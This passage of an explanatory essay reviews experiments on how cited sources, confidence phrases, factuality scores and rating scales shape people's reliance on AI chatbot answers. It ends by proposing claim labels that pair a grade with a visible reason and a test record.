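Sources can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025; not the team that compared models' mistakes) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from an imaginary assistant. Clickable sources made participants rely more on the right answers and less on the wrong ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. The task may explain why this result differs from Li and Aral's. Someone trying to answer a factual question correctly has more reason to open a source than someone rating a summary of a policy debate.

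The number of links in an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy, though users who don't open them may judge the answer that way. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but was third in accuracy, with 94% of its answers correct. GPT-5 cited sources second most often and was fifth in accuracy, with 85%.

A familiar name can be just as misleading. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) uses the same Ipsos survey and reports that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, around 25% when they were neutral about it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why false attributions matter. When Gemini credited a broadcaster with a claim but linked to a different site, users could have trusted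 the answer because they trusted the broadcaster.

### How expressed doubt changes reliance

Phrases that sound similar can have very different effects. In an experiment described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of the time when it began "I'm pretty certain it's". They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time for "I'm completely sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. But a developer that lets a model choose its own phrases can't assume users will understand them as intended.

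Getting users to rely less on AI answers is useful only if they mainly discount the false claims. Li and Aral highlighted parts of some answers in orange for low certainty and green for high certainty. Trust fell even when an answer had both colors, and it fell further when the answer had only orange. Li and Aral did not test whether the colors helped people separate true statements from false ones. People who saw the colors also clicked less and spent less time on the results, whereas a warning should make them do more of both. Biswas and Lin found that, in real conversations, expressions of uncertainty were slightly more closely associated with requests for evidence than with disputes.

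By contrast, in an earlier experiment reported in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying factuality scores increased trust in the model overall. Participants who had thought the answer inaccurate began to trust it more, and those who had thought it accurate began to trust it less. Some of this movement toward the middle might have happened with any second rating, even without the scores.

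*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was right, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. A grade may therefore need to come with a visible record of the model's accuracy. A developer has little commercial reason to add that record if honest labels make people trust its product less.

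### Do rating scales persuade better than text?

Fact-checkers have used simple grades for years. PolitiFact, for example, rates statements on a scale that goes down to "Pants on Fire". In an experiment published by the American Press Institute in 2015, Amazeen and colleagues compared a plain-text fact check with one that also had a rating scale. In their results, lower scores mean the correction worked better.

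| Who made the false statement | No fact check | Text only | Text and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal company official | 39.2 | 32.8 | 30.9 |
| Politician | 42.1 | 39.7 | 40.3 |

The rating helped slightly with the company official's statement and not at all with the politician's. But when readers could choose, they picked the version with a rating. A rating may attract readers to a correction even if it does little to persuade them. Every rated version also included the text, so the experiment doesn't show that a rating can replace the text. Compact codes can also confuse people. The non-experts in Kelly and colleagues' experiment did not consider E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5.

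### Which labels the evidence favors

The evidence is strongest for a short label that combines a grade with a specific reason. The reason should be visible without a click, since few people open citations. The assistant should show the supporting sentence from the cited page beside the claim and state whether it opened that page. If it has no page to cite, it should avoid phrases such as "experts say" and tell the user where to check.

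| Claim in the SPJ answer | Possible label |
|---|---|
| 3: 93% of votes favored the revised code | Very likely. Opened SPJ Colorado's announcement (supporting sentence shown here). |
| 4: The code bars publishing articles drafted by AI | Uncertain. Inferred, with no page opened. To check, read the approved code. |
| 7: The society wrote its first code in 1926 | Very likely. Remembered, with no page opened. To check, read the society's history of its code. |

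Even for claim 7, which is false, the label would direct the freelancer to the page that exposes the error.

The grades should come from a fixed list that gives a percentage range for each term, because people respond differently to similar phrases. Each grade should link to its test record, for example "outside testers found 176 of 200 such claims true". Users would then have some of the information they would otherwise have to gather by catching errors themselves.

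Some users will miss errors even when they are shown the evidence. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions in which a model had highlighted the supporting facts. They took about 47 seconds per answer and accepted 84% of the right ones, but recognized only 55% of the wrong ones. If a quick look at a label works about as well, the share of errors it catches (d) is about 0.55. That may be enough for a small decision, but the user should still open the page when a mistake would be serious.

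These experiments tested parts of such a label, mostly by measuring trust. To test the whole label, a developer could show it to a random group of users, then measure how many false claims they accept and how many true ones they reject. If users simply accepted fewer claims of both kinds, the label would have made them more cautious without helping them tell true from false.
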